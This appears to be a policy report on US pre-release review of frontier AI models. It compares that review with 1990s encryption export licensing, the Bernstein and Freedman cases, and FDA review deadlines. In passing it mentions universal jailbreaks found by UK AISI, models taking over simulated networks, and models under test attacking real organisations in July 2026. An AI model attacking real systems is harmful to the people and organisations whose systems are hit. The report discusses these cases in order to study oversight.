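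His doubts about expertise are harder to test. Altman's praise is weak evidence, but his description of officials finding specific problems suggests that somebody in government knew how to look for them. It is unclear whether officials found the important ones, because CAISI's results are secret and UK AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks.

Ball's argument that rules would become obsolete was better supported. OpenAI had stressed that GPT-5.6 stayed below "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. By early September, it had submitted for review Astra, a model it rated "Critical". A simple rule written in June, such as one allowing only models below "Critical", would have needed rewriting within about ten weeks.

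Approving a model quickly addresses Ball's complaint about delay, but not the one about missing requirements. Another developer could learn from GPT-5.6 that approval was possible in two weeks, but not what to build or test to get it. An unexplained approval may also be wrong, a danger that Ball's argument doesn't cover. People worried about catastrophe have as much reason to demand a published explanation for an approval as companies have for a refusal.

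### What the delay cost

GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after the date OpenAI had planned. Most claims about the harm this delay caused are made without supporting evidence.

Ball gives no figures for his claim that delay uses up the few months in which a laboratory earns back its training costs. If a model earned its money evenly over four months, a 13-day delay would lose about a tenth of it, which is serious but not ruinous. OpenAI may have lost less, because Fable 5 was also off the market until July 1 and some customers could wait. Ball worries more about the data centres under construction, since nobody spends $100 billion on one to serve the hundred or so companies a government allows. He thought a market panic was possible, but a two-week delay can't show whether he was right, because his prediction depends on restrictions lasting much longer.

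OpenAI and Ball both argue that restrictions deprive defenders of useful tools. Irregular's tests provide some evidence that GPT-5.6 was useful, since it found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that let users with read-only access change or delete any data. But nobody has counted the flaws that stayed open because defenders lacked the model for 13 days. The number may be small, because Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggested that maintainers were already receiving reports faster than they could fix them. The delay would do more harm to a company that could search and repair its own code but was not among the 20 or so with access.

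Another objection, which Mowshowitz quotes from the AI commentator Andrew Curran, is that the restrictions slow releases but not training, so the gap between the models that laboratories use themselves and the ones they sell "will steadily widen". Mowshowitz agrees that development continues at the same pace, but concludes that the public will stay a fixed amount of time behind. He thinks the first few weeks of delay do little harm, because preparing a release takes time anyway and many releases feel rushed. Delays of several months would worry him, because he and Curran both put Chinese models about nine months behind American ones, and a two-month review would reduce that lead to seven months.

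Mowshowitz is right if reviews stay the same length, because every new model then arrives late by the same amount and the delays do not add up. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated, a model 13 days behind can handle tasks about 6% shorter, and one two months behind can handle tasks about a quarter shorter. Curran would be right if reviews grew longer with each model, or if laboratories used their unreleased models to speed up their own research. Nobody has measured how much either effect would add.

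Ball also fears for democracy if only a small group of companies and officials can use the best models, because they will probably be people who are already powerful. No benchmark can measure this harm, and a 13-day delay does little to cause it. His argument is a better objection to letting the government choose customers than to letting it test a model before release.

### Three critics and three remedies

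The libertarian Cato Institute, the progressive Center for American Progress and the centre-left think tank Third Way all objected that officials were making these decisions without clear criteria or adequate explanations. All three wanted Congress to replace the arrangement, but they disagreed about how much power over releases the government should have afterwards.

The Cato Institute dislikes any form of approval before release, but it considers the White House's informal version worse than the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, which it calls deeply flawed. A drug regulator acts under a law that limits its powers, and it must give technical reasons that a company can challenge. The White House, by contrast, can use any available legal tool, such as export controls, against a company that annoys it. Cato expects companies that refuse the voluntary tests to face retaliation.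 It wants a law that covers only significant risks and subjects regulators to oversight.

The Center for American Progress is most concerned about President Trump, who it argues took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress and could use it to favour a company in which he or his family had invested. Officials could also secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release. The think tank does not claim that such favouritism or secret demands occurred with GPT-5.6. Unlike Cato, it is willing to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. Any use of that power would have to be disclosed and could be challenged in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it.

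In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for Third Way, Sexton (2026) worries about both unequal treatment and weak safety. He asks whether officials would have acted against GPT-5.5 if someone had phoned them about a jailbreak in it, as happened with Fable 5. He argues that if decisions depend on a company's relationship with the White House, a more dangerous model may get through. Any laboratory can also leave a voluntary system. Third Way therefore wants more government control than Cato does, through mandatory reviews with time limits.

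Sexton's evidence for unequal treatment is weak. He claims that GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 have similar capabilities, but he bases this on a comparison of their coding skills, which are not the same as hacking skills. He also published in August but did not discuss the restrictions on GPT-5.6, which make it harder to argue that officials were interested only in Anthropic. Still, Anthropic received a legal order that took its models away from people already using them, while OpenAI received a request before its launch and could keep serving a small group. OpenAI had also cooperated early, so favouritism is not the only possible explanation for the difference.

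The remedies proposed by Cato and the Center for American Progress do not fit the GPT-5.6 case well, because officials made a request without using any formal power and OpenAI agreed. A court could do little about that, and a law limiting export controls would not stop officials from making such requests. The law would make a request less frightening, though, because the company would know that officials had fewer ways to punish a refusal.

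A mandatory review like Third Way's would at least produce a formal decision that a company could challenge, and by a set date. It would also need a standard for models to meet, and Ball argues that nobody yet knows how to write a good one. If Congress created the review before anyone knew how, officials would be legally required to make the kind of judgement they made about GPT-5.6, with just as little to base it on.

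### Later models

Altman predicted in July that the next review would be "a much smoother process". He did not say when the review of Astra began or ended, so outsiders cannot check his prediction.

Mowshowitz had expected the government to adopt something more formal within weeks or months, and thought people would then better understand its demands. The August framework fitted his timetable, but most people could learn nothing from it because it was secret. He also expected openly published models, which the framework reportedly exempts, to reach Mythos's level within a year or so.

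## Encryption export licences in the 1990s and the law on open-ended licensing

The United States used export controls to restrict software long before the Commerce Department's 2026 letter to Anthropic. In the 1990s, exporting an encryption program generally required a licence, and officials could refuse one whenever they thought the export might harm national security or foreign policy. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, persuaded two courts that this was unconstitutional. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion, so the opinion is not binding, but its reasoning bears directly on the problems with licensing software without a clear standard or a firm deadline.

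### Bernstein's three years of questions

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and two short programs in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He wanted to publish all of it.

At the time, the State Department kept most encryption software on the United States Munitions List, alongside weapons. Disclosing listed technical data to a foreigner counted as an export even inside the United States. *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Bernstein's attempt to follow these rules. On June 30, 1992, he asked whether the paper and the programs were covered. The department replied in August that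 Snuffle was a "defense article", which left him unsure about the paper. In July 1993 he asked again, listing five items separately, and in October the department told him that all five were defence articles.

Bernstein sued in 1995. That June the department explained that its rulings had covered only the two programs, and that the paper did not appear to be restricted. It had taken him almost exactly three years to learn that he could probably publish the paper. The correspondence dealt only with whether he needed a licence, and he would still have had to apply for one to export the programs.

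### Why officials feared strong encryption

American intelligence agencies relied on intercepting and decoding foreign messages. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), warned that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets hide information from the United States. He mentioned military communications, terrorists and drug smugglers. In *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy*, Clinton (1996) also named international criminal organisations that could threaten Americans. He acknowledged that people increasingly used encryption for legitimate privacy, and that the export market mattered to the American economy.

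Clinton's order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which reviewed them case by case. In it, he determined that an export could do harm even if comparable foreign products existed, and declared that court review of those products' availability would expose classified information. The Commerce Secretary could consider foreign competition but did not have to. Exporters therefore lost their best argument, that a restriction keeps little from an adversary who can get the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic also used this argument in 2026.

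Exporting encryption source code on a floppy disk required a licence, but exporting the same code in a printed book did not, so a foreign programmer could buy the book and type the code in. Officials defended the distinction by saying that they were controlling what the code did, not the ideas in it.

### Freedman's three safeguards

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The main rules for licences to speak come from a case that began in 1962, when Ronald Freedman, a theatre owner in Baltimore, decided to test Maryland's film censorship law. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, he chose an unobjectionable French film about the 1916 Irish revolution and refused to submit it to the censors. Maryland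 admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him for showing it without a licence.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Maryland law set no time limit for the censors' decision, and an owner whose film was refused had to start a court case himself. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the first ruling came after four months and the final victory after six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case, but an owner with little at stake in one film might never sue, so a wrong refusal could easily stand.

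The justices let states require the advance submission of films, on three conditions:

- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either issue a licence or go to court to stop the film.
- The court must decide promptly, and any restraint before its decision must be as brief as possible.
- The censor must prove that the film is not protected speech.

The reasoning was that a censor's business is to censor, so he is likely to care less about free expression than an independent judge would. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an administrative process lasting 50 to 57 days before a case went to court was too long.

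A deadline does little good if the official can refuse for any reason he likes. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance under which a mayor could refuse permits for newspaper racks by saying they were not in the public interest. A newspaper that needs such a permit has a reason to avoid criticising the mayor, even if he never abuses his power. If he does, the newspaper will struggle to prove it, because almost any refusal fits the standard.

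### How the Ninth Circuit panel applied the rules

On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority first decided that source code was expression, because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code can control a computer. The majority replied that a computer cannot run source code until someone translates it into object code, and that a text can be useful and still have some protection.

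The majority found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked the fixed deadline and prompt court review that *Freedman* required. Officials could refuse a licence if an export was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the majority called "little better than no constraint at all". They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but there was no time limit after a referral. Internal appeals had to finish only "within a reasonable time", and the regulations barred courts from reviewing the final decision. Because the rules had already failed on deadlines and court review, the panel did not decide whether the government also had to start the court case and bear the burden of proof.

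In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit majority added that court review would probably have been meaningless anyway, since the officials' discretion had no explicit limits. Without explicit limits, a judge can hardly find that an official exceeded them. This is a good legal reason to think a missing standard does more harm than a missing deadline, because without a standard an appeal is also of little use.

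The majority also cited evidence that the system discouraged criticism. Software vendors had told the National Research Council that they had reason not to voice their complaints about export controls, because they were at the mercy of the regulators.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw encryption source code mainly as a tool, since most people who get it want to protect their messages and have no interest in discussing the code. He thought Bernstein might well show that the rules had violated his own rights, but should not have been able to get the whole scheme struck down. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with the majority, granted that Nelson's view of code had some validity.

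The victory lasted less than five months. The digital-rights group EFF (1999) reported that the court had agreed to the government's request for a rehearing before a larger group of judges. The Ninth Circuit's order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion on September 30, and the larger group never ruled. The opinion therefore binds no court, even within the Ninth Circuit, although a judge may still find it persuasive. Courts are still bound by *Freedman*, which is a Supreme Court precedent.

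### From individual licences to a timed review

While Bernstein's lawsuit continued, the government gradually relaxed the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government eased them for financial institutions and for products with key recovery, which gives someone other than the user a way to obtain the key. In 1998 it relaxed the rules for products with 56-bit keys generally, and for stronger products going to certain customers, such as insurance companies.

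A key's length in bits is easy to state and check, so a company could read the rules and know which side of the threshold its product was on before applying. But the threshold measured only how hard the encryption was to break by trying every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 56 bits allow about 72 quadrillion, but the threshold was bound to become outdated as computers became faster.

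In September 1999, two weeks before the court withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion, the administration announced that it would drop the limit on key length for most customers. Under rules issued in January 2000, a company could export encryption of any strength to non-government customers almost anywhere after one technical review, except in countries under embargo or accused of supporting terrorism. American companies needed no technical review to share encryption with their foreign subsidiaries, or encryption technology with those subsidiaries' foreign employees in the United States (Federal Register, 2000). The 2026 letter, by contrast, cut off even Anthropic's own foreign staff.

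The reviews were supposed to take 30 days, but the law firm WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* reported in June 2000 that they could take two months or more. Companies could still begin exporting to non-government customers 30 days after submitting a product, so a slow review did not automatically delay those sales. In October, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

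This was a real review deadline, because missing it had a consequence. It is also a risky model for AI. If a reviewer missed something in an encryption product, American agencies might lose the ability to read some messages. That is bad, but far less serious than releasing a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A better lesson from the encryption rules may be that a government can start with strict controls and narrow them as it learns which exports matter.

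### "Arbitrary and capricious"

"Arbitrary", a word critics often use for the 2026 restrictions, has a narrower meaning in American administrative law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation for its choice. They are not supposed to substitute their own policy for the agency's.

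In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the regulator had dropped a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags from Standard No. 208, the crash-protection rule, because it doubted the belts would do much good. The Supreme Court called this arbitrary and capricious because the regulator had not considered requiring airbags alone. An official can therefore be honest and still act arbitrarily in the legal sense, and even a very strict decision can be lawful if he explains it properly.

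The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's work under it from the provisions on court review and public comment in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A company therefore generally can't get an export control struck down just because it is arbitrary and capricious, even if the department published no reasons for it. The company can still argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it, as the customer who sued over the 2026 letter did, or that the control violates the Constitution. The courts in *Bernstein* heard a constitutional claim even though the regulations barred judicial review of licence decisions.

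De Mooy says regulated companies already have minimum rights to written reasons and an appeal to another authority, and she includes export controls among her examples. This overstates exporters' rights, because their ordinary appeal stays inside the Commerce Department. Since the usual challenge is unavailable, much depends on whether the First Amendment protects AI models.

### Whether an AI model is speech

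The Supreme Court has never decided whether software, or the text that a model produces, is speech. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting dangerous models, consider the parts of a model separately in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them, much as Bernstein's colleagues read and discussed his code.

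They think the First Amendment probably does not protect the weights, because nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn what the author thinks, and the numbers exist to instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*. The panel expressly gave no opinion on object code, so the decision does not support the comparison.

There is a decent argument for protecting weights as well. The panel protected source code partly because other cryptographers could turn it into a working program and test it, and researchers publish weights partly so that others can examine a model in the same way. But Nelson's objection is even stronger for weights than for source code, because most people who download a model surely want to use it.

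Serving a model from the developer's own servers raises a different issue, because the public mostly receives text. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect that text as the speech of the person using the model, and they note that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive speech. They doubt that a model has rights of its own, since corporations have speech rights only because they are associations of people.

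EFF, which fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, argued in June 2026 that freedom of expression requires access to AI tools and that restricting them raises the same constitutional concerns. It says the encryption cases helped establish the principle that "code is speech". That is correct even without the withdrawn opinion, because the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But the court also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they review a restriction on it.

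SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* makes the more specific complaint that Anthropic and the Commerce Department privately negotiated the limits on what Claude Fable 5 would answer. A filter that blocks working attack code is much easier to defend than a secret agreement about a model's political answers, which would be alarming. However, Fable 5's filter also stopped some ordinary programming requests.

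Export rules already contain some protection for speech. Harvard Law Review describes an exception for software that is already widely disseminated as a reflection of First Amendment values and a plausible defence for Anthropic. That defence seems better suited to published model weights than to Fable 5, which many people could use but nobody outside the company could copy.

If a model's weights get less protection than its answers, the government would have more freedom to restrict the release of weights, which cannot be undone, and less freedom to cut off access to a model on a developer's servers. That would be a sensible result, though courts would reach it for reasons that have little to do with safety.

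### Whether a licensing scheme would survive

Mark and Scher believe a well-designed scheme would probably survive even if courts treated models as speech. It would need clear standards for approval, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify a refusal.

How strictly a court reviewed the scheme would depend partly on whether it targeted the content of speech. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on noise at concerts, must be substantially related to an important government interest. A content-based rule, which singles out a subject or opinion, must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test. Testing whether a model can take over a computer network seems fairly content-neutral. A rule against answering questions about making pathogens singles out a subject, and Mark and Scher accept that a court might well apply the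 stricter test.

Mark and Scher think the government could pass even that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching designated terrorist organisations how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that the organisations were about to attack the United States. Lower courts have also upheld restrictions on code because of what it does, including restrictions on software that simulates nuclear reactions. Mark and Scher expect judges to take biological weapons more seriously than loss of control, which may seem too abstract to them. They wrote before the incidents of July 2026, which gave the government more concrete evidence.

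The distinction also affects whether a deadline is required. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about park event permits, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral scheme did not need *Freedman*'s safeguards. The Court still required adequate standards to guide officials and allow courts to review their decisions. A government might therefore be able to license models without a short deadline, but a scheme without adequate standards would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

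Opponents have good reasons to distrust the claim that safety tests are neutral. Almost everything a language model does, including operating other software, begins as text, so a rule about what it does also governs what it writes. Mark and Scher acknowledge that training a model to be safer can shift its political answers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues more broadly in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk.

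The burden of proof may be the hardest part to design. Mark and Scher want companies to demonstrate that their models are safe before release, but *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the censor. A law could reconcile the two by requiring the developer to run the tests and the government to prove in court that the results justify a refusal. This would work reasonably well for a model that had broken into a simulated network, but badly for biology, where developers have said only that they could not rule out their models helping a novice. The government would often lose such a case, even if caution was the right policy.

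A legally adequate standard would be easier to write than a scientifically good one. Courts want a rule definite enough to limit officials and let a judge check their decisions, and a crude capability test could meet that requirement before the science is settled. A secret threshold makes officials' decisions much harder to check, because a developer cannot easily argue that they misapplied a rule it has never seen. While the federal review remains voluntary, though, officials can avoid most of these questions, because a developer that agrees to wait has no licence refusal to challenge in court.

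## United States drug approval: standards, expert staff and review deadlines

If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects a new medicine, the company gets a formal decision that it can challenge, under a law that states what it had to prove. An AI developer in a voluntary review has no such decision to challenge and no law setting out what it must prove. The United States built its drug system slowly. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not stop a company from launching one. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how scientific advances and a series of regulatory crises led to review before sale in the 1930s and, in 1962, to a requirement that companies prove their drugs work.

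### How the FDA decides

A company first tests a drug on animals and then needs the FDA's consent to test it on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients. According to Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, human trials typically last five to ten years and involve thousands of patients, and about 90% of the drugs that enter them never receive approval. After the trials, the company sends the FDA an application that can run to 100,000 pages or more.

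The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, though it often accepts fewer and shorter trials through its faster routes. No single safety threshold applies to all drugs, because doctors accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. The standard therefore specifies the kind of evidence a company must provide, and experts make the final judgement. This is less precise than the injury limit in a crash test, but a company can still plan its trials around it years in advance.

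The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). They work in divisions that specialise in different kinds of disease. Tabarrok's *An FDA Report Card* examined nearly 200 products launched between 2004 and 2012 and found that performance varied widely among 12 divisions, even though they all applied the same law.

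When the FDA refuses a drug, it sends the company a letter describing what was wrong with the application, so the company knows what to fix before it tries again. Anthropic says the letter that shut down its models contained no such details.

An approval covers particular doses and uses, and the FDA can later change the warnings on the label, ask for more studies or take the drug off the market. Follow-up is often poor. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count in which companies had committed to 85 studies of drugs approved in 2008 and had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later.

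### Fees in return for target times

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained mostly that the FDA was slow. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications and use the money to hire staff. In return, the FDA agreed to target times for its decisions. It now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months (originally twelve) and 90% of priority applications, which are for drugs that promise a significant improvement, within six.

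KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law forces the FDA to meet these targets. But the fee programme that pays its reviewers expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and an agency that kept missing its targets could lose that money. Any penalty for lateness therefore falls on the agency, and a late drug is neither approved nor refused automatically. This arrangement avoids the worst feature of most review deadlines, and a government could copy it for AI.

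The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after 2012 (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024, *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*). The drop can't be credited entirely to the review targets, because the same law paid for more reviewers. An AI testing office with a budget of $10 million a year would struggle to meet a deadline without new staff.

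Fees also bring the regulator closer to the companies it regulates. Before each renewal of the fee laws, the FDA prepares a letter listing what it will do in exchange for the money. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* links these laws to a more cooperative relationship with industry. An agency reviewing frontier AI could become even more dependent on the companies it regulates, because only a handful of developers would pay its fees.

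### Drugs approved just before the deadline

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether review deadlines led to hasty decisions. It compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

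The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. In Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Daniel Carpenter, the lead author, rechecked the data and posted it online with a 151-page memo. He admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

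Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, or roughly 13 and 11 drugs, all approved between 1993 and 2005. With so few cases, four or five missed warnings change the percentages considerably, though the gap remained after the correction. By this count, only 28% of the drugs were deadline approvals, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides evidently disagreed about basic facts, such as which drugs belonged in which group.

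In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and other colleagues studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After the 1992 law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell sharply once the deadline passed. When the target for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the cluster of approvals moved with it. This is strong evidence that the deadlines affected when officials decided.

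To assess safety, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs from the years after the law. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times higher odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times higher odds of a safety withdrawal. They suspect that deadline pressure does the most harm in the final stage of review, when officials settle the label warnings and risk-management plans. For an AI model, the corresponding work would be checking its safeguards.

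FDA staff disputed this paper as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported data errors and missing variables, and said that after they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Some of the pattern could also arise without deadlines making reviews less safe, because easy drugs can win approval early and the drugs still under review near a deadline may be riskier to begin with. The 2012 analysis adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but could not adjust for doubts that reviewers never recorded in a usable form.

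Schick, Miller and colleagues later used the FDA's own records in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017) and found that little of the easily measured information available during a review predicted later safety problems. If they are right, another month with the same file would not have helped much, and only more patients would have revealed the danger. FDA employees had an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible for rare side effects. There is good evidence that deadlines cause bunching, but weaker evidence that the bunching harms patients.

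### December approvals

Officials also rush approvals when no rule requires it. Cohen and colleagues found that December accounted for 15% of American drug approvals between 1980 and 2016, and for 21% in a sample from Europe and Asia. An even spread across the year would give about 8%. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in Asia, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States. The most likely explanation is that people want to finish pending work before a break.

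Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects. Companies do not seem to have caused this by submitting their worst drugs at a convenient time, since American drugs with formal deadlines in December had no such increase. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, the FDA answered that before the 1992 law almost 40% of its approvals came in December, and that approvals had been more evenly spread since. If so, the official deadlines reduced the December rush, even if they created another before each deadline, and abolishing them might bring the December rush back.

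Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. They could not count the patients saved by faster approval, so they do not claim that rushing did more harm than good. The benefits of faster approval can be large. According to *Special FDA designations for drug development*, priority drugs were twice as likely as standard drugs to need label changes after approval, but their median benefit was equivalent to about nine weeks of healthy life per patient, compared with less than three days for standard drugs.

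These officials erred towards approval, the opposite of what Ball predicted for AI. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an approval is visible output, while its harms may take years to appear. A refusal brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients. A reviewer of AI systems would face similar pressure from developers, but might fear blame more because a cyberattack could expose a bad approval within days.

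None of this research recommends unlimited time for review. *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) reported that Carpenter and his co-authors were not arguing for abandoning deadlines, only that other mechanisms might balance speed and care better. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which officials re-examine drugs approved in a busy period before anyone can sell them. A reviewer of AI models could similarly let a small group use a model while it rechecks the parts of its review that it had rushed.

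### A gatekeeper's two errors

A gatekeeper can let a dangerous product through or block a safe one. Reducing one error usually increases the other, unless the gatekeeper gets a better test. For an AI model, the expected gain from a review, compared with letting every model out, is:

net benefit = p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·V − C

Here p is the chance that a model is dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss averted by catching one. On the other side, f is the share of safe models that the reviewer wrongly blocks, V is the value of releasing a safe model, and C is the cost of the review, including the delay.

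Suppose that 1% of models are dangerous, a dangerous model would cause $100 billion of damage, a safe one is worth $10 billion and each review costs $0.4 billion. These figures are invented for illustration. The table compares a skilled reviewer, who catches 80% of dangerous models and blocks 2% of safe ones, with a reviewer who decides by coin toss.

| Invented example, in $ billion per model | Loss averted | Value of safe models blocked | Cost of review | Net benefit |
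|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled reviewer (s = 80%, f = 2%) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | about +0.2 |
| Coin toss (s = f = 50%) | 0.50 | 4.95 | 0.40 | about −4.9 |

The danger is the same in both rows, so the difference between them comes entirely from the reviewer's skill. Even the skilled reviewer's gain would disappear if the share of safe models blocked rose from 2% to 4%.

Even a very high risk justifies a review only if the test can tell dangerous models from safe ones. If the loss were $1 trillion, the skilled reviewer would gain about $7.4 billion per model, and the coin toss would still lose about $0.35 billion. At some higher level of danger the coin toss would also produce a gain, but a ban on every model would produce a larger one. When s and f are equal, as they are for a coin toss, the formula reduces to s × [p·L − (1 − p)·V] − C. If the part in brackets is positive, the best choice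 is to block every model, and if it is negative, the best choice is to block none. In either case the government can save the cost of the review.

In the same example, developers would often have a good case for appeal. Of 10,000 models, 100 would be dangerous. The skilled reviewer would block 80 of those but also 198 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about seven in ten blocked models would be safe. Drug regulators have an easier starting point, because most drugs that enter human trials turn out not to deserve approval.

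The formula treats a refusal as final and fully effective, and neither is likely for AI. If a foreign developer releases an equally dangerous model six months later, blocking the American one averts only part of L. If a wrongly blocked model is released after two weeks, the public loses only a small part of V. A mistaken short restriction therefore does much less harm than a mistaken permanent one, which favours temporary holds when the test is poor.

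The prospect of a review may also do good. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a demanding regulator leads a company to test more, and that the company has reason to behave well because it will also need approval for its next product. That could lower p, but the effect depends on the company knowing which tests the regulator will care about.

### The conditions that make drug approval work

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing plus a government veto that depends on the results. They ask which features of the drug industry make such regulation workable, and how many of those features frontier AI shared in 2024.

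A drug regulator knows what it is approving because a molecule stays the same after the decision, whereas an AI model changes when someone trains it further, gives it new tools or alters its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, but officials could reasonably have approved one and refused the other. Legislators would also have to decide whether a new safeguard makes a model a new product. If so, every repair would have to wait for another review, but otherwise a developer could weaken a filter after approval without one.

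The regulator also needs to know which companies to watch. Frontier AI developers are fairly easy to identify, since few companies can afford to train such models and the largest training runs use data centres that are hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper training could allow many smaller developers to enter the field. The firms that build products on a model also affect its risk, and they often know less about it than its developer does.

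The biggest gap is in testing. Drug reviewers know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have enough patients to estimate how often each occurs. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to the worst harms from AI, or even list them all. Red-teamers tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined, and Carpenter and Ezell compare their work to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which failed to include a large enough fall in house prices.

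This gap has narrowed for cyberattacks since they wrote. UK AISI can report how often a model takes over a simulated company network, though it had only ten attempts per model, while a drug trial may have thousands of patients. The result is also a stand-in for real damage. The FDA often accepts stand-ins, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer survival, and can ask companies for studies after approval to confirm the real benefit. A regulator reviewing AI models could likewise approve a model on its test results and require the developer to report actual misuse. The tests for biological weapons and loss of control are much further from meeting the drug standard.

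A regulator must also be able to check that companies have done the tests. The FDA knows about drug trials because it has to permit them and because hospitals, universities and statisticians are involved. AI developers can run tests alone and decide what to record. Carpenter and Ezell point to banking, where US government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners, as an example of what close oversight requires.

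Approval at the point of sale suits products that do little harm before then. A failed drug can go unsold, but someone can steal an unreleased AI model, and in July 2026 models under test attacked real organisations. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a government might have to approve some training runs as well as releases. National approval also offers less protection for AI than for drugs, because a model released abroad can be used to attack computers anywhere, while American drug approval protects American patients even if another country has no regulator.

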